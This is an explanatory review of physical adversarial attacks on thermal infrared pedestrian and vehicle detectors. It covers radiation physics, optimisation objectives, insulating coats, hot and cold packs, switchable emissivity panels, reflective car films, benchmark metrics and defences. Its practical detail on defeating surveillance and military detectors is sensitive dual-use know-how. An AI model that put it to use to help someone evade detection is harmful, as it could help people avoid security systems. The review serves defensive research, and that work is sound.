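# Defending thermal infrared detectors against physical adversarial heat patterns

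## What does a thermal detector see, and how can a heat pattern mislead it?

Thermal cameras form images from the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm. They need no lamp or daylight, so a person on a cool street at midnight shows up as a bright shape. The image often goes first to an object detector, a neural network that returns a labelled box for each person or vehicle.

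Thermal detectors are used for driving and surveillance. In Electronic Design's *11 Myths About Thermal Imaging for Cars*, an executive of a thermal-sensor maker, who has a commercial interest in the technology, argues that automatic braking for pedestrians fails at night because ordinary cameras cannot see in the dark and radar resolves too little detail. Armed forces use thermal imaging on drones, at fixed posts and in weapon sights. Detectors in defence often form the first stage of a chain that alerts a human operator, as *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) points out, so nobody may look at a person whom the detector has missed.

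A heat pattern is an arrangement of hotter- or colder-looking areas, placed on or near a target, that makes the detector miss the target. Someone looking at the same image would usually still notice a person wearing or holding something odd. Classic thermal camouflage, by contrast, tries to remove the target's heat signature altogether.

### Emitted and reflected radiation

Every surface above absolute zero radiates. An ideal emitter, or black body, gives off a power per square metre that depends only on its temperature. A real surface gives off a fraction ε of that, and this fraction is its emissivity:

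M = εσT⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. An opaque surface also reflects whatever it does not absorb. Good absorbers are equally good emitters (Kirchhoff's law), so the reflected fraction is 1 − ε, and the total that leaves a surface in surroundings at temperature T₀ is

M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT₀⁴

A surface at 30 °C (303 K) gives off about 478 W/m² if it is an ideal emitter. Suppose it is in a room at 20 °C (293 K) and is covered with a film of emissivity 0.1, also at 30 °C. The film emits only 48 W/m² but reflects 376 W/m² from the room, for a total of about 424 W/m². A camera set for an ideal emitter converts that total to a temperature of about 21 °C. The surface looks nine degrees colder than it is because most of the radiation leaving it is reflected from the cooler room.

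*Implementing of infrared camouflage with thermal management* reports an effect of this kind. A coated sample, heated to 45 °C and then 60 °C against a 20 °C background, read as 25.6 °C and 31.7 °C on a thermal camera. The sum above gives those readings for an emissivity of roughly 0.2 to 0.25.

If the surroundings are also at 30 °C, the emitted and reflected radiation total 478 W/m² whatever the emissivity, and the film looks the same as the bare surface beside it. If the surroundings are warmer than the person, the film looks warmer too. An attacker therefore can't rely on low-emissivity film to produce a fixed contrast, because the contrast depends on the difference in temperature between the target and whatever the film reflects. Patterns that heat, cool or insulate change the surface temperature T instead, and the weather affects them in different ways.

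Cameras receive only part of this radiation. *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing* (Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues, 2014) explains that air absorbs almost all radiation between 5 and 7.5 micrometres, so makers build cameras for the bands on either side that air transmits well, mid-wave (about 3 to 5 micrometres) and long-wave (about 8 to 14). An object at 30 °C radiates most strongly near 9.6 micrometres, which favours long-wave cameras for people and vehicles.

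The T⁴ law applies to the total radiation across all wavelengths, not to a single band. By Planck's law, which gives the power at each wavelength, one extra degree near room temperature adds about 1.6% to the radiation at 10 micrometres and about 4% at 4 micrometres. Emissivity also varies with wavelength. The worked example therefore gives only the approximate size of the effect, and a film that reads as 21 °C on one camera may not on another that works in a different band.

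Air matters a little even inside the clear windows. It absorbs part of what the target sends and adds some radiation of its own. Usamentiaga and colleagues write the signal at the camera as

W = τ[εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT₀⁴] + (1 − τ)σTₐ⁴

where τ is the share of radiation that the air lets through and Tₐ is the air's temperature. They treat τ as very close to one in ordinary measurement, though it falls with distance and humidity.

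### From sensor to box

Most uncooled thermal cameras use microbolometers, which are arrays of tiny elements that absorb radiation, warm slightly and change in electrical resistance. The camera measures energy in a band of wavelengths, and temperature is inferred from that energy, according to Electronic Design. A typical camera records each reading on a 14-bit scale of 16,384 levels and can detect differences of 20 to 50 thousandths of a degree between points. Its software then maps the readings onto far fewer shades of grey, usually with warm areas bright, which introduces further weaknesses.

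The grey image goes to the detector. Much of the research on heat patterns attacks some version of YOLO, a family of detectors that process the whole image in a single pass. Developers commonly take a network already trained on colour photographs and train it further on thermal images. Strack, Waseda and colleagues did this in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) by expanding the single grey channel to the three that the network expects.

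The detector's output is easiest to see in an older version, YOLOv2. The network divides the image into a grid with cells 32 pixels wide and makes five predictions per cell, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. Each candidate has a position and size, an objectness score (how likely it is that the box holds any object at all) and a class score for each kind of object. The software discards candidates whose score falls below a threshold, commonly around 0.4 or 0.5, and merges duplicates. An attacker therefore only needs to bring a score just below the threshold, not to zero.

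Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tested which score an attacker should lower, using printed patches in visible light. They pasted patches onto stored photographs of pedestrians and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found, with its detections on the untouched photographs taken as 100% recall. A patch of random noise reduced recall to 87%, and one optimised to lower the class score reduced it only to 78%. A patch optimised to lower objectness reduced it to 26%, and one optimised to lower the product of the two scores reduced it to 39%.

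They also found that the class score is a poor target. Lowering the "person" score tends to raise the score for another class. In one run the patch came to resemble a teddy bear, so the detector still drew a box but changed the label. Such a patch also transfers poorly to detectors that have no teddy-bear class. Lowering the objectness score removes the box itself. Attackers targeting infrared detectors took up this method, and *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes minimising the highest objectness score as widely adopted.

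Recent detectors no longer have an objectness score to attack. *TACO* (2024), a study of camouflage for trucks, notes that YOLOv8 dropped the score as redundant, and Ultralytics' current documentation, *YOLO Architecture Explained*, lists only boxes and class scores as outputs. Attackers now target the class scores directly. This probably makes little difference for a detector whose only class is "person", since an attack can't shift the label to another class such as "teddy bear". For a detector with many classes, the 2019 comparison is a reason not to assume that an attack success rate measured on YOLOv3 will hold for a newer version.

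### How an attacker computes a pattern

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, set out the objective that most later work shares. In slightly simplified notation:

minimise over δ: (1/N) Σᵢ Eₜ[ obj(xᵢ ⊕ t(δ)) ]

Here δ is the pattern, xᵢ is one of N images of people, t is a random change to the pattern, ⊕ means pasting the pattern onto the person, and obj is the detector's highest objectness score for the resulting image. Eₜ is the average over the random changes. The attacker holds the detector's weights fixed, computes how each part of the pattern affects the score, changes the pattern slightly to lower the score, and repeats. An extra penalty keeps the pattern smooth or cheap to make.

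Averaging over N people yields a universal pattern, which the attacker can reuse on anybody. Setting N = 1 yields an instance-specific pattern, tailored to a single image, which is usually stronger in theory but harder to use on a street. Computing the gradients requires access to the detector's internals, so this is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker, who sees only the detector's outputs, can search by trial and error or optimise a pattern against their own detector and hope that it transfers to the target.

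The average over t is called expectation over transformation (EOT) and comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Earlier attacks on image classifiers tended to fail when the camera moved. Athalye and colleagues included such changes in the optimisation. At each step they drew random rotations, scales, brightness changes and noise, and kept only what worked on average. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100.

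Making a pattern robust to a wider range of changes requires a larger alteration, and the method does not cover changes that the attacker did not sample. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) varied position, angle, scale, brightness, contrast and noise, and modeled how cloth deforms. Varying brightness and contrast can approximate a warmer or colder scene, but it does not reproduce a film whose contrast reverses when the surroundings become warmer than the wearer.

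### Why heat patterns are coarse

An attacker can print almost any image in visible light but cannot print a temperature. A thermal image has one channel instead of three, and heat spreads, so a warm spot has no sharp edge. The bulb that Zhu and colleagues filmed in 2021, for example, appeared as a smooth Gaussian blob. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that emissivity-altering materials keep crisper edges but offer only two or three intensity levels. In the clothing study, each cell of the pattern is either insulated or not.

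Resolution is the other constraint. The bulb study kept only people more than 120 pixels tall and made the patch a fifth of the person's height, so the patch on the smallest people was about 24 pixels tall. At longer range, the details of fine stripes or grids in the image become finer than the spacing of the sensor's elements and show up as false, coarser patterns.

A coarse heat pattern can still mislead a detector. In digital tests, a patch in which each pixel could take any grey value lowered the accuracy of YOLOv3 by about 75%, but Zhu and colleagues abandoned it because its noisy grey pixels would be hard to reproduce physically. They replaced it with a patch of 22 Gaussian spots, which had nearly a thousand times fewer adjustable numbers and still lowered accuracy by 64%. For the clothing, they tried basic patterns from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 cells. The 20 by 20 pattern worked best,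 with a drop of 87.7%, and finer grids did slightly worse. Strack and colleagues nonetheless expect simple patterns to be easier to defend against, because a defender has less variety to prepare for.

A grey patch in a stored image is therefore not yet a heat pattern. *InfraPatch* (2026), which attacks models that describe infrared images in words, says that restricting its patches to one channel does not model any thermal material.

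### How researchers score attacks and defences

A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box well enough, normally when the shared area is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. Lowering the score threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that results:

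AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

with p the precision at recall r. The mean over classes is mAP. The label AP@0.5 marks the half-overlap rule, and some papers average over stricter overlaps as well, which gives lower numbers for the same detector.

Clean accuracy is a detector's score on unattacked images. A drop in clean accuracy matters a great deal to an operator because it affects the detector every day, while attacks are rare.

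Two practices inflate reported attack results. The first is scoring the detector against its own output. In both of their studies, Zhu and colleagues treated the detector's output on clean images as ground truth, which gave it a perfect starting score, although its AP against human labels was only about 85%. The second is leaving out a blank-patch control. Any board held in front of the chest hides part of the body, and in the digital bulb test a blank patch alone lowered AP by 30%, nearly half the drop from the optimised patch, so only the rest of that drop is due to the pattern.

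Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets that the detector misses under attack. It depends on a single score threshold. Papers differ in which threshold they use and in whether they count people the detector would have missed anyway. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds. If an attack lowers a person's score from 0.9 to 0.3, it is a full success under ASR at a threshold of 0.5, but the detection may still add to AP. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 95.59% and an AP reduction of 60.51% for their attack in digital tests. Attacks therefore can't be ranked by comparing ASR from one paper with AP from another.

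Researchers can test a pattern digitally, by drawing it into stored images, or physically, by making it and filming it. The bulb pattern lowered AP by 64% digitally but by only 34% when people carried the real board past a camera at 3 to 15 metres, and the blank board's effect fell from 30% to 15%. Strack and colleagues therefore treat digital attacks as an upper bound on what an attacker can do. That is reasonable for a given pattern in a given scene, but the bound may not hold in other scenes, because a stored image also fixes the weather, the distance and the camera.

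### Two ways to train a more robust detector

Augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training data, such as copies with random patches pasted over people. The detector learns to recognize partly hidden bodies, and the method takes little computation because it doesn't require computing an attack.

Adversarial training uses inputs that someone has optimised to make the current model fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the standard form:

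minimise over θ: E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the error of a model with weights θ on image x, whose correct answer is y, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by changing the image in small steps that raise the error, bringing the total change back into S after each step. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The attack and training alternate, so each new attack is computed against the current model.

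A model with a small error in this formula resists every change in S, but the formula doesn't cover changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change, but only by at most a small fixed amount, whereas a heat pattern changes one region drastically and leaves most of the image alone. Even within S, success was partial, since their best model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack. Researchers have since applied the method to thermal images, for example in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

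Either kind of training should be tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one newly optimised against the defended detector. Testing with a pattern made for the old model can show only that the old pattern no longer works.

### The datasets

Five collections of images recur in this research.

- **FLIR ADAS**, from the camera maker FLIR, holds 10,228 thermal images from streets and highways in Santa Barbara, California, taken between November and May.
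- **KAIST** pairs colour and thermal images of pedestrians, filmed from a car by day and by night.
- **M3FD** pairs visible and infrared images of road and campus scenes, with labels for people and several types of vehicle.
- **LLVIP** pairs visible and infrared views of pedestrians in low light, from fixed cameras placed much as surveillance cameras are.
- **CVC-14** contains visible and thermal pedestrian images from day and night.

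Studies that use the same dataset do not always test on the same images. The bulb study used 301 test images from FLIR ADAS, the clothing study used 2,027, and Strack and colleagues used 84, which contained 154 people. For patterns of varying shape and position, Strack and colleagues used 97 images from CVC-14, each already cropped around a single person, which is an easier task than finding someone in a whole street.

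## How do heated, cooled and insulating patterns hide a person?

An attacker can put a heat pattern on a body by adding heat, blocking the body's own heat, cooling the surface, or changing how strongly the surface radiates. Researchers have tried all four methods on people. The attacker uses an optimiser to place the hot or cold areas, but the material limits what can be varied. A bulb always looks much the same to the camera, so the optimiser can only change its position. A sheet of insulation can have any outline but appears in a single shade of grey.

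### Heat sources

The first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector, in 2021, used a board of lit bulbs. Zhu and colleagues measured how one lit bulb looks to a thermal camera, then kept that appearance fixed and optimised only the bulbs' positions. Adding bulbs had a diminishing effect. Nine bulbs lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) by 46 points in digital tests, but going from 22 to 36 lowered it by less than three more points.

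In the physical test, people walked the same path three times, once with the lit board, once with a blank board of the same size and once with empty hands. AP fell by 34.48 points with the lit board and by 14.91 with the blank one. In the digital test, a patch of random noise reduced detection slightly less than a blank patch did, so the lit spots have to be in the right places to add much to the effect of a blank board.

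The attack's strength also depended on the patch's size. When Zhu and colleagues doubled the digital patch's side length, the AP loss rose from 64 to 95 points, and when they halved it, the attack lost most of its effect.

A glowing board is easy to notice, and it adds heat to a person who may be trying to hide it. The same group later put heating films into clothing. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these films still need a power supply and careful control, which makes them hard to use for long. Most later attacks on person detection use materials that need no power.

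### Insulating clothing

Insulation keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface, so a covered area looks dark in a thermal image. The "QR code" clothing of 2022 uses a grid of insulated and bare cells. Nobody can predict which part of a garment will face the camera or how it will crease. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the grid across the whole cloth and, during optimisation, pasted randomly cropped and warped pieces of it onto people in the training images.

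Five volunteers were filmed turning on the spot in four garments of the same size. The optimised clothing lowered YOLOv3's AP by 64.6 points. Clothing with a random grid lowered it by 28.3, fully insulated clothing by 22.8 and ordinary clothing by 4.0. The optimised pattern worked best from the front and back, and least well from the side, where less of it is visible to the camera.

A flat pattern pasted onto a photograph poorly represents a coat on a moving body, so Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, built a three-dimensional body and coat. They covered both with real infrared photographs of clothing, taken indoors and outdoors, by day and by night. The optimiser moved and rotated square insulating patches on this model while a virtual camera viewed it from every side, and a term in the objective kept the patches from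 overlapping. In the real garment the patches are on the inside, so the coat looks ordinary to a passer-by.

The attack targeted YOLOv9, a much newer detector than YOLOv3. The researchers filmed the same volunteers in three coats and labelled 6,000 images by hand. The optimised coat had an attack success rate of 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors. A coat with the same number of patches in random places had rates of 26.53% and 23.03%, and an ordinary coat had rates of 7.12% and 8.38%. This is the best-controlled physical result in the group, because the random coat differs from the optimised one only in where the patches are.

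The attack success rate was 81.06% when the wearer stood with arms hanging, but it fell to 60.79% when crossed arms hid part of the pattern.

### A single insulating patch

An attacker may not need a whole garment. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) describes an adversarial infrared patch (AIP), a single piece of insulation whose outline and position on the body are both set by an optimiser.

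The method begins with a mask in which every pixel on the person may be insulated or left bare. The objective has three parts:

- the detector's highest confidence score, which should fall;
- a penalty that keeps the covered area small and pushes each pixel towards a clear yes or no;
- a term that favours covered pixels whose neighbours are also covered.

With the first part alone, digital ASR was 100%, but the covered pixels were scattered over the body like a QR code. With all three parts, the pixels merged into one compact patch and ASR fell to 93.60%. An attacker therefore loses little effectiveness by using a patch simple enough to make.

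Wei and colleagues also tested the effects of shape and position separately. The learned shape had an attack success rate (ASR) of 59.68% in random positions. Ordinary shapes, such as squares and triangles, had an ASR of 54.16% in the learned position and never hid anyone in random positions.

In the physical test, with the camera four metres away indoors, ASR was 94.67% from the front, 83.38% at 30 degrees to either side and 76.70% when the person sat down. Each rate was measured on about 200 video frames, and the physical results include no plain patch for comparison.

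Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, found a neater way to search for an outline. They write the boundary of the patch as a Fourier series:

F(t) = Σₖ cₖ e^(ikt), with k from −K to K and t from 0 to 2π

F(t) is a point in the plane, written as a complex number, that moves once round the boundary as t increases. The coefficients for k = 1 and −1 set the basic ellipse, and higher values of k add finer detail. Every set of coefficients gives a closed curve, so the objective needs no term to keep the patch in one piece. The method turns the curve into an image by computing how many times it winds round each pixel, which is zero for pixels outside the shape. This computation is smooth enough for the optimiser to calculate how a small change in a coefficient affects the detector's score.

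The attack was optimised on a single image, but in filmed tests it also worked on other people, clothes and poses. With a threshold of 0.5, ASR was 88% for a person walking between 35 and 25 metres from the camera. In some scenes an unpatched person stood nearby, which confirms that the detector was working but doesn't show what effect a plain patch of the same area would have had.

### Hot and cold packs

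Adhesive warming and cooling packs hold a fairly steady temperature for hours and fit under clothing. HOTCOLD Block (HCB), from 2023, places them within a grid of nine cells on the wearer's front. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) removes the grid. Its attack, AdvIB, can vary each block's position, angle, length and whether it is hot or cold, and it puts blocks on the front, side and back.

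HCB and AdvIB are both black-box attacks. AdvIB starts with a population of random arrangements, recombines them and keeps the ones that most reduce the detector's confidence. Against YOLOv3, the search took an average of 473 queries per image. In the AdvIB researchers' own comparison, AdvIB had a physical attack success rate of 93.0% from the front, compared with 64.8% for HCB.

In the digital control, at the setting that Hu and colleagues chose for their main tests, optimised blocks had an ASR of 49.2%, only slightly above the 44.6% for random blocks of the same number and size. The difference in AP was larger. AP fell from about 91% before the attack to 57.4% with random blocks and 39.8% with optimised ones. Even so, random placement accounts for about two thirds of the loss in AP.

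Later attacks used curved strips (AdvIC), grids (AdvGrid) and simple geometric shapes (AdvIG). Chen and colleagues argue that searching over such shapes limits the attacker to patterns too simple to disturb a detector's deeper layers, especially against a cluttered background.

The Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA), which Hu, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the same pattern of cold, curved-edged patches for everyone. To find that pattern, the method repeatedly adjusts fifty candidate designs, moving each towards the best version it has reached so far and the best that any of the fifty has reached. At every step, it pastes each design onto all the people in the dataset, with random creases, shifts and noise, and scores the design by the detector's average confidence.

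UPPA had a physical attack success rate of 92.59% against YOLOv3 over 232 images. Hu and colleagues report no control test with blank or random cold patches, so it is unclear how much of that rate is due to the pattern. They also describe UPPA as the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors and class the bulb board and the "QR code" clothing as instance-specific. This seems inconsistent with the earlier papers, in which Zhu and colleagues optimised both over a whole training set of people. UPPA does appear to be the first universal pattern found by black-box search.

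UPPA's physical ASR is far higher than its digital ASR of 62.42% against the same detector, and AdvIB shows a similar gap. Patterns usually work less well in physical tests than in digital ones. These results differ probably because the digital images show many different people in real streets, while the physical ones show a few volunteers a few metres from the camera, with the pattern in full view. A physical ASR above 90% from such a test is therefore not an estimate of how often the attack would work in a street.

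### Switchable emissivity

AdvDyn, an attack by Chen and colleagues, changes how strongly a surface radiates without changing its temperature. It uses an array of 24 small panels. Applying a voltage shifts their emissivity by up to 0.32, which changes their apparent temperature by 2 to 3 °C. The wearer can therefore switch patterns as the background changes.

Most attacks lower the detector's final score. AdvDyn instead targets the network's intermediate features, and is designed to make the person's features resemble those of the background.

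Chen and colleagues optimised one pattern for open country and one for city streets. In the country, the switchable device had an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.35% with the country pattern and 68.63% with the city pattern. In the city, it had an ASR of 56.25% with the city pattern and 41.67% with the country pattern. Switching to the matching pattern raised the ASR by about 14 points in either place. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the highest figure in the detailed results for the device is 82.35%. Fixed versions made from foil and tape did better than the device when matched to their surroundings, with 91.18% in the country and 80.43% in the city, so making the pattern switchable currently reduces its effectiveness.

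The digital ASR of 95.59% needs the same care, because it comes from the researchers' own images. On the FLIR images ASR was 81.18%.

### How much of the effect is mere covering?

A defender wants to know how much of an attack's damage comes simply from hiding part of the body, because a detector that copes badly with partly hidden people has an ordinary weakness that ordinary training might fix. (How well such training works is a question for later sections.)

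In physical tests with a proper control, covering or random placement accounts for between a fifth and a little under half of the effect. The blank board caused 43% as much AP loss as the bulb board. The random "QR code" garment caused 44% as much loss as the optimised one. For the 3D-modelled coat, random patches achieved 27% of the effect indoors and 21% outdoors, after subtracting the people YOLOv9 missed in ordinary coats.

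Digital tests give a much wider spread:

| Attack | Measure | Optimised | Random or plain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb pattern | AP loss | 64.1 points | 29.7 (blank), 25.1 (noise) |
| "QR code" grid | AP loss | 87.7 points | 57.9 (random), 30.1 (blank) |
| 3D-modelled coat | ASR | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Hot and cold blocks (AdvIB) | ASR | 49.2% | 44.6% |
| AdvDyn | ASR | 81.2% | 5.4% |
| Single patch (AIP) | ASR | 93.6% | 0% |

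Part of the spread between attacks comes from the strength of their optimisers. AdvIB ran only ten rounds of a black-box search, so its best arrangement may be little better than a lucky random one. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues replaced UPPA's swarm with random search, which keeps the best of many random designs, the attack success rate fell only from 62.42% to 55.41%. Attacks that follow the detector's gradients beat chance by a larger margin.

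Wei and colleagues also kept only images in which the detector was already highly confident about the person. A plain patch might lower such a score from 0.95 to 0.75, which doesn't count as a success at a threshold of 0.5. The control result of 0% therefore doesn't mean that plain patches are harmless. On a street, many people are far away, half hidden or already close to the threshold, and a small drop in score is enough to hide them.

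### Why full insulation works less well than a pattern

A garment insulated in about half its cells weakened detection more than a fully insulated one, even though full insulation hides the most heat. Similarly, adding patches to the 3D-modelled coat raised its digital ASR to 86.38%, but adding two thirds more lowered it to 83.73%. Larger patches also helped only up to a point.

A fully insulated torso is dark, but it is still a smooth shape with a human outline, a warm head above it and warm legs below. Detectors are trained on many such shapes, because people wear thick coats in cold weather and the FLIR images date from November to May. A pattern puts strong edges in the middle of the body, where people don't normally have any. This explanation is partly conjecture, but Hu and colleagues found some supporting evidence when they mapped which parts of the image YOLOv3 relied on. The cold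 patches left its response to the torso weak and diffuse, rather than moving it to another object.

Contrast is the other requirement. In AdvIB's digital tests, dark blocks had an ASR of 73.89%, while blocks about as bright as the pedestrians had 28.09%. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect, with ASRs of 82.44% for black, 60.39% for white and 34.78% for a grey close to the background. For UPPA the differences were smaller, with black at 62.42% and white at 51.59%. Cold patterns tend to work better than hot ones when the body is brighter than the scene, and any pattern loses contrast as its apparent temperature approaches that of the body around it. Hot weather can reduce the contrast of insulation in this way, as a later section explains.

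### How the threshold changes the score

Yong and colleagues argue that much of this literature overstates how well the attacks work, because researchers count a person as hidden once the detector's confidence drops below a high threshold such as 0.7. They rebuilt a 2023 attack that used a smooth-edged patch. The patch lowered the detector's confidence only slightly, so its attack success rate was about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6.

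Their own attack is stronger but still depends heavily on the threshold. Between 25 and 35 metres, its physical attack success rate was 88% at a threshold of 0.5, 60% at 0.3 and 11% at 0.1. In a night-time test at 20 metres, the rate was 100% at 0.7, 96% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.3.

The main physical results use different rules:

| Attack | Physical result | Physical control | Threshold | Basis of the score |
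|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | AP −34.48 points | Blank board, −14.91 | None (AP) | Precision and recall |
| "QR code" clothing | AP −64.6 points | Random grid, −28.3 | None (AP) | Precision and recall |
| 3D-modelled coat | ASR 80.11% indoors | Random patches, 26.53% | 0.7 | All labelled people |
| AIP | ASR 94.67% from the front | None | 0.5 | All video frames |
| AdvIB | ASR 93.0% from the front | None | Not given | People detected before the attack |
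| UPPA | ASR 92.59% | None | 0.5 | People detected before the attack |
| Fourier shape | ASR 88% at 25–35 m | None | 0.5 | Not given |
| AdvDyn device | ASR 82.35% in the country | Mismatched pattern, 68.63% | 0.3 | Not given |

The 3D-modelled coat has the lowest ASR in the table, but its evidence is stronger than that for the attacks above 90%, because its test covers every viewing angle and has a matched control. Its score includes people the detector would have missed anyway, which inflates it by seven or eight points, and its detection threshold of 0.7 is lenient. Zhu and colleagues defend that threshold by arguing that a much lower one would produce too many false detections. When they varied it from 0.1 to 0.9 in digital tests, the optimised coat stayed clearly ahead of the random one throughout.

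AP avoids the choice of threshold, but it depends on how the detections rank against one another, so an attack that lowered every score by the same amount would leave it unchanged. Yong and colleagues' shape hid most people from YOLOv3 at ordinary thresholds, yet AP fell only from 100% to 91%. They say earlier studies often computed AP from confident detections alone, which exaggerates the drop in AP.

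If attacked people still appear in the detector's output with low scores, an operator can recover many of them by lowering the threshold, but will also get more false alarms. It is unclear how many more, because Yong and colleagues tested about 120 people whom the detector had found with the highest confidence, and a cluttered street would produce many more false candidates. How well this works also depends on the detector. The same kind of attack reduced AP to 30% for RetinaNet and 21% for Faster R-CNN, so lowering the threshold would recover far fewer people with those detectors.

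Attack success rates also fall when competing researchers rerun an attack. Chen and colleagues measured a 23.66% success rate for AIP against YOLOv5, while Wei and colleagues had measured 93.60% against YOLOv3. The two tests used different detectors and permitted different patch areas, and researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's attack, so a fair rerun would probably give a figure between the two.

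### Which detectors fail most?

The studies cover three broad families of detectors. YOLO and RetinaNet find and classify objects in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and Libra R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each one. DETR and its relatives use a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the image to one another.

| Detector | Family | UPPA | AdvIB | AdvDyn |
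|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 89.91% | 45.1% | 59.57% |
| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage | 85.05% | 43.4% | – |
| Libra R-CNN | Two-stage | 75.00% | 50.8% | – |
| YOLOv3 | Single-pass | 62.42% | 49.2% | – |
| RetinaNet | Single-pass | 44.30% | 78.8% | 85.83% |
| YOLOv8 | Single-pass | – | – | 23.95% |
| DETR | Transformer | 20.20% | 32.1% | 49.54% |

These are digital ASRs on FLIR images. Two-stage detectors fail most under UPPA, but RetinaNet fails most under the other two attacks. Differences between the trained detectors are unlikely to explain why the UPPA and AdvIB rankings differ. Chengyin Hu led both studies, and the six detectors they share have identical clean AP scores to the decimal, which suggests that they are the same trained models. The ranking therefore depends on the pattern, so a defender can't use results from one attack to choose a safe convolutional detector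 (one that builds up its picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels).

DETR looks more robust, with the lowest ASR in two of the columns and the second lowest in the third. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network that uses the whole image can partly reduce the effect of a local disturbance. But the advantage isn't stable. When they optimised UPPA on the LLVIP images, its ASR was 61.54% against DETR and 72.22% against a variant called Deformable DETR.

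Patterns made for one detector family also transfer poorly to another. The "QR code" pattern made for YOLOv3 lowered the digital AP of Libra R-CNN by 32.7 points, but that of Deformable DETR, a transformer, by only 13.7. Optimising against four convolutional detectors at once raised the losses to 66.9 points for Libra R-CNN and 24.7 for Deformable DETR.

UPPA patterns made for DETR seem to transfer very well, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% against Mask R-CNN and 80% against Faster R-CNN. However, both rates would fit a test on only 20 people, and the patterns' ASR of 20.20% against DETR itself is consistent with hiding 20 people out of 99. If Hu and colleagues tested transfer only on the people already hidden from DETR, the sample was tiny and the people in it were unusually easy to hide.

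The 3D-modelled coat is the hardest test of the idea that transformers are safer. A pattern made for YOLOv9 alone had a digital ASR of 26–31% against four transformer detectors and 50–58% against three other versions of YOLO. Zhu and colleagues then optimised a new pattern against YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR together. Among the nine detectors not used in the optimisation, its ASR was highest against DETR, at 81.03%. YOLOv8, which had resisted AdvDyn, was second at 80.28%.

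The gain also appeared in real coats, though the numbers were smaller. Against DINO, another transformer, the physical attack success rate rose from 18.55% to 57.29%. Switching to a transformer therefore gives real protection against an attacker who prepared only for YOLO, but much less against one who also prepared for a transformer.

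## What is different about hiding a vehicle?

A car keeps its shape, so an attacker who wants to hide one doesn't have to allow for the pattern shifting, as it does when a person's clothes crease or they cross their arms. Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, note that a pedestrian's thermal signature changes continuously because the body is not rigid. A car's heat is less predictable, however, because its temperature differs from panel to panel and changes with use, while a person's body stays at about the same temperature. The attacker also has to allow for cameras that may see the car from any side or from above.

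### Engine heat, sunlight and the reflected sky

After a drive, a car is hottest around the engine and exhaust. The tyres warm as they flex, and a tank's tracks warm in much the same way. These parts cool at different rates once the vehicle stops, so it looks different an hour later than it did on arrival.

Sunlight adds heat that depends on the colour of the paint. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, use this formula for the temperature of a sunlit surface:

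T = (αG/(εσ) + Tₐ⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the share of sunlight that the surface absorbs (about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white), G is the sunlight's power per square metre, and Tₐ is the air temperature. The formula leaves out cooling by the air, so the temperatures it gives are much too high. For a black surface of emissivity 0.9 in sunlight of 800 W/m² on a 25 °C day, it gives about 112 °C. It still correctly predicts that a black car in the sun is warmer than a white one.

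Cars also reflect their surroundings. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, put the emissivity of a car's surface at about 0.8 and that of aluminium film at about 0.1. The film therefore reflects about 90% of the radiation that reaches it. On a roof or bonnet, most of that radiation comes from the sky, which looks very cold to a thermal camera in clear weather.

Suppose a car's panels are at 40 °C, the sky looks like a surface at −20 °C, and the surroundings at street level are at 25 °C. The sum of emitted and reflected radiation then gives roughly these readings:

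| Panel | Paint | Film | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, facing the sky | 30 °C | −12 °C | 42 °C |
| Door, facing the street | 37 °C | 26 °C | 11 °C |

The same film has about four times as much contrast on a vehicle's roof as on its door, but the roof would lose that advantage under a concrete ceiling.

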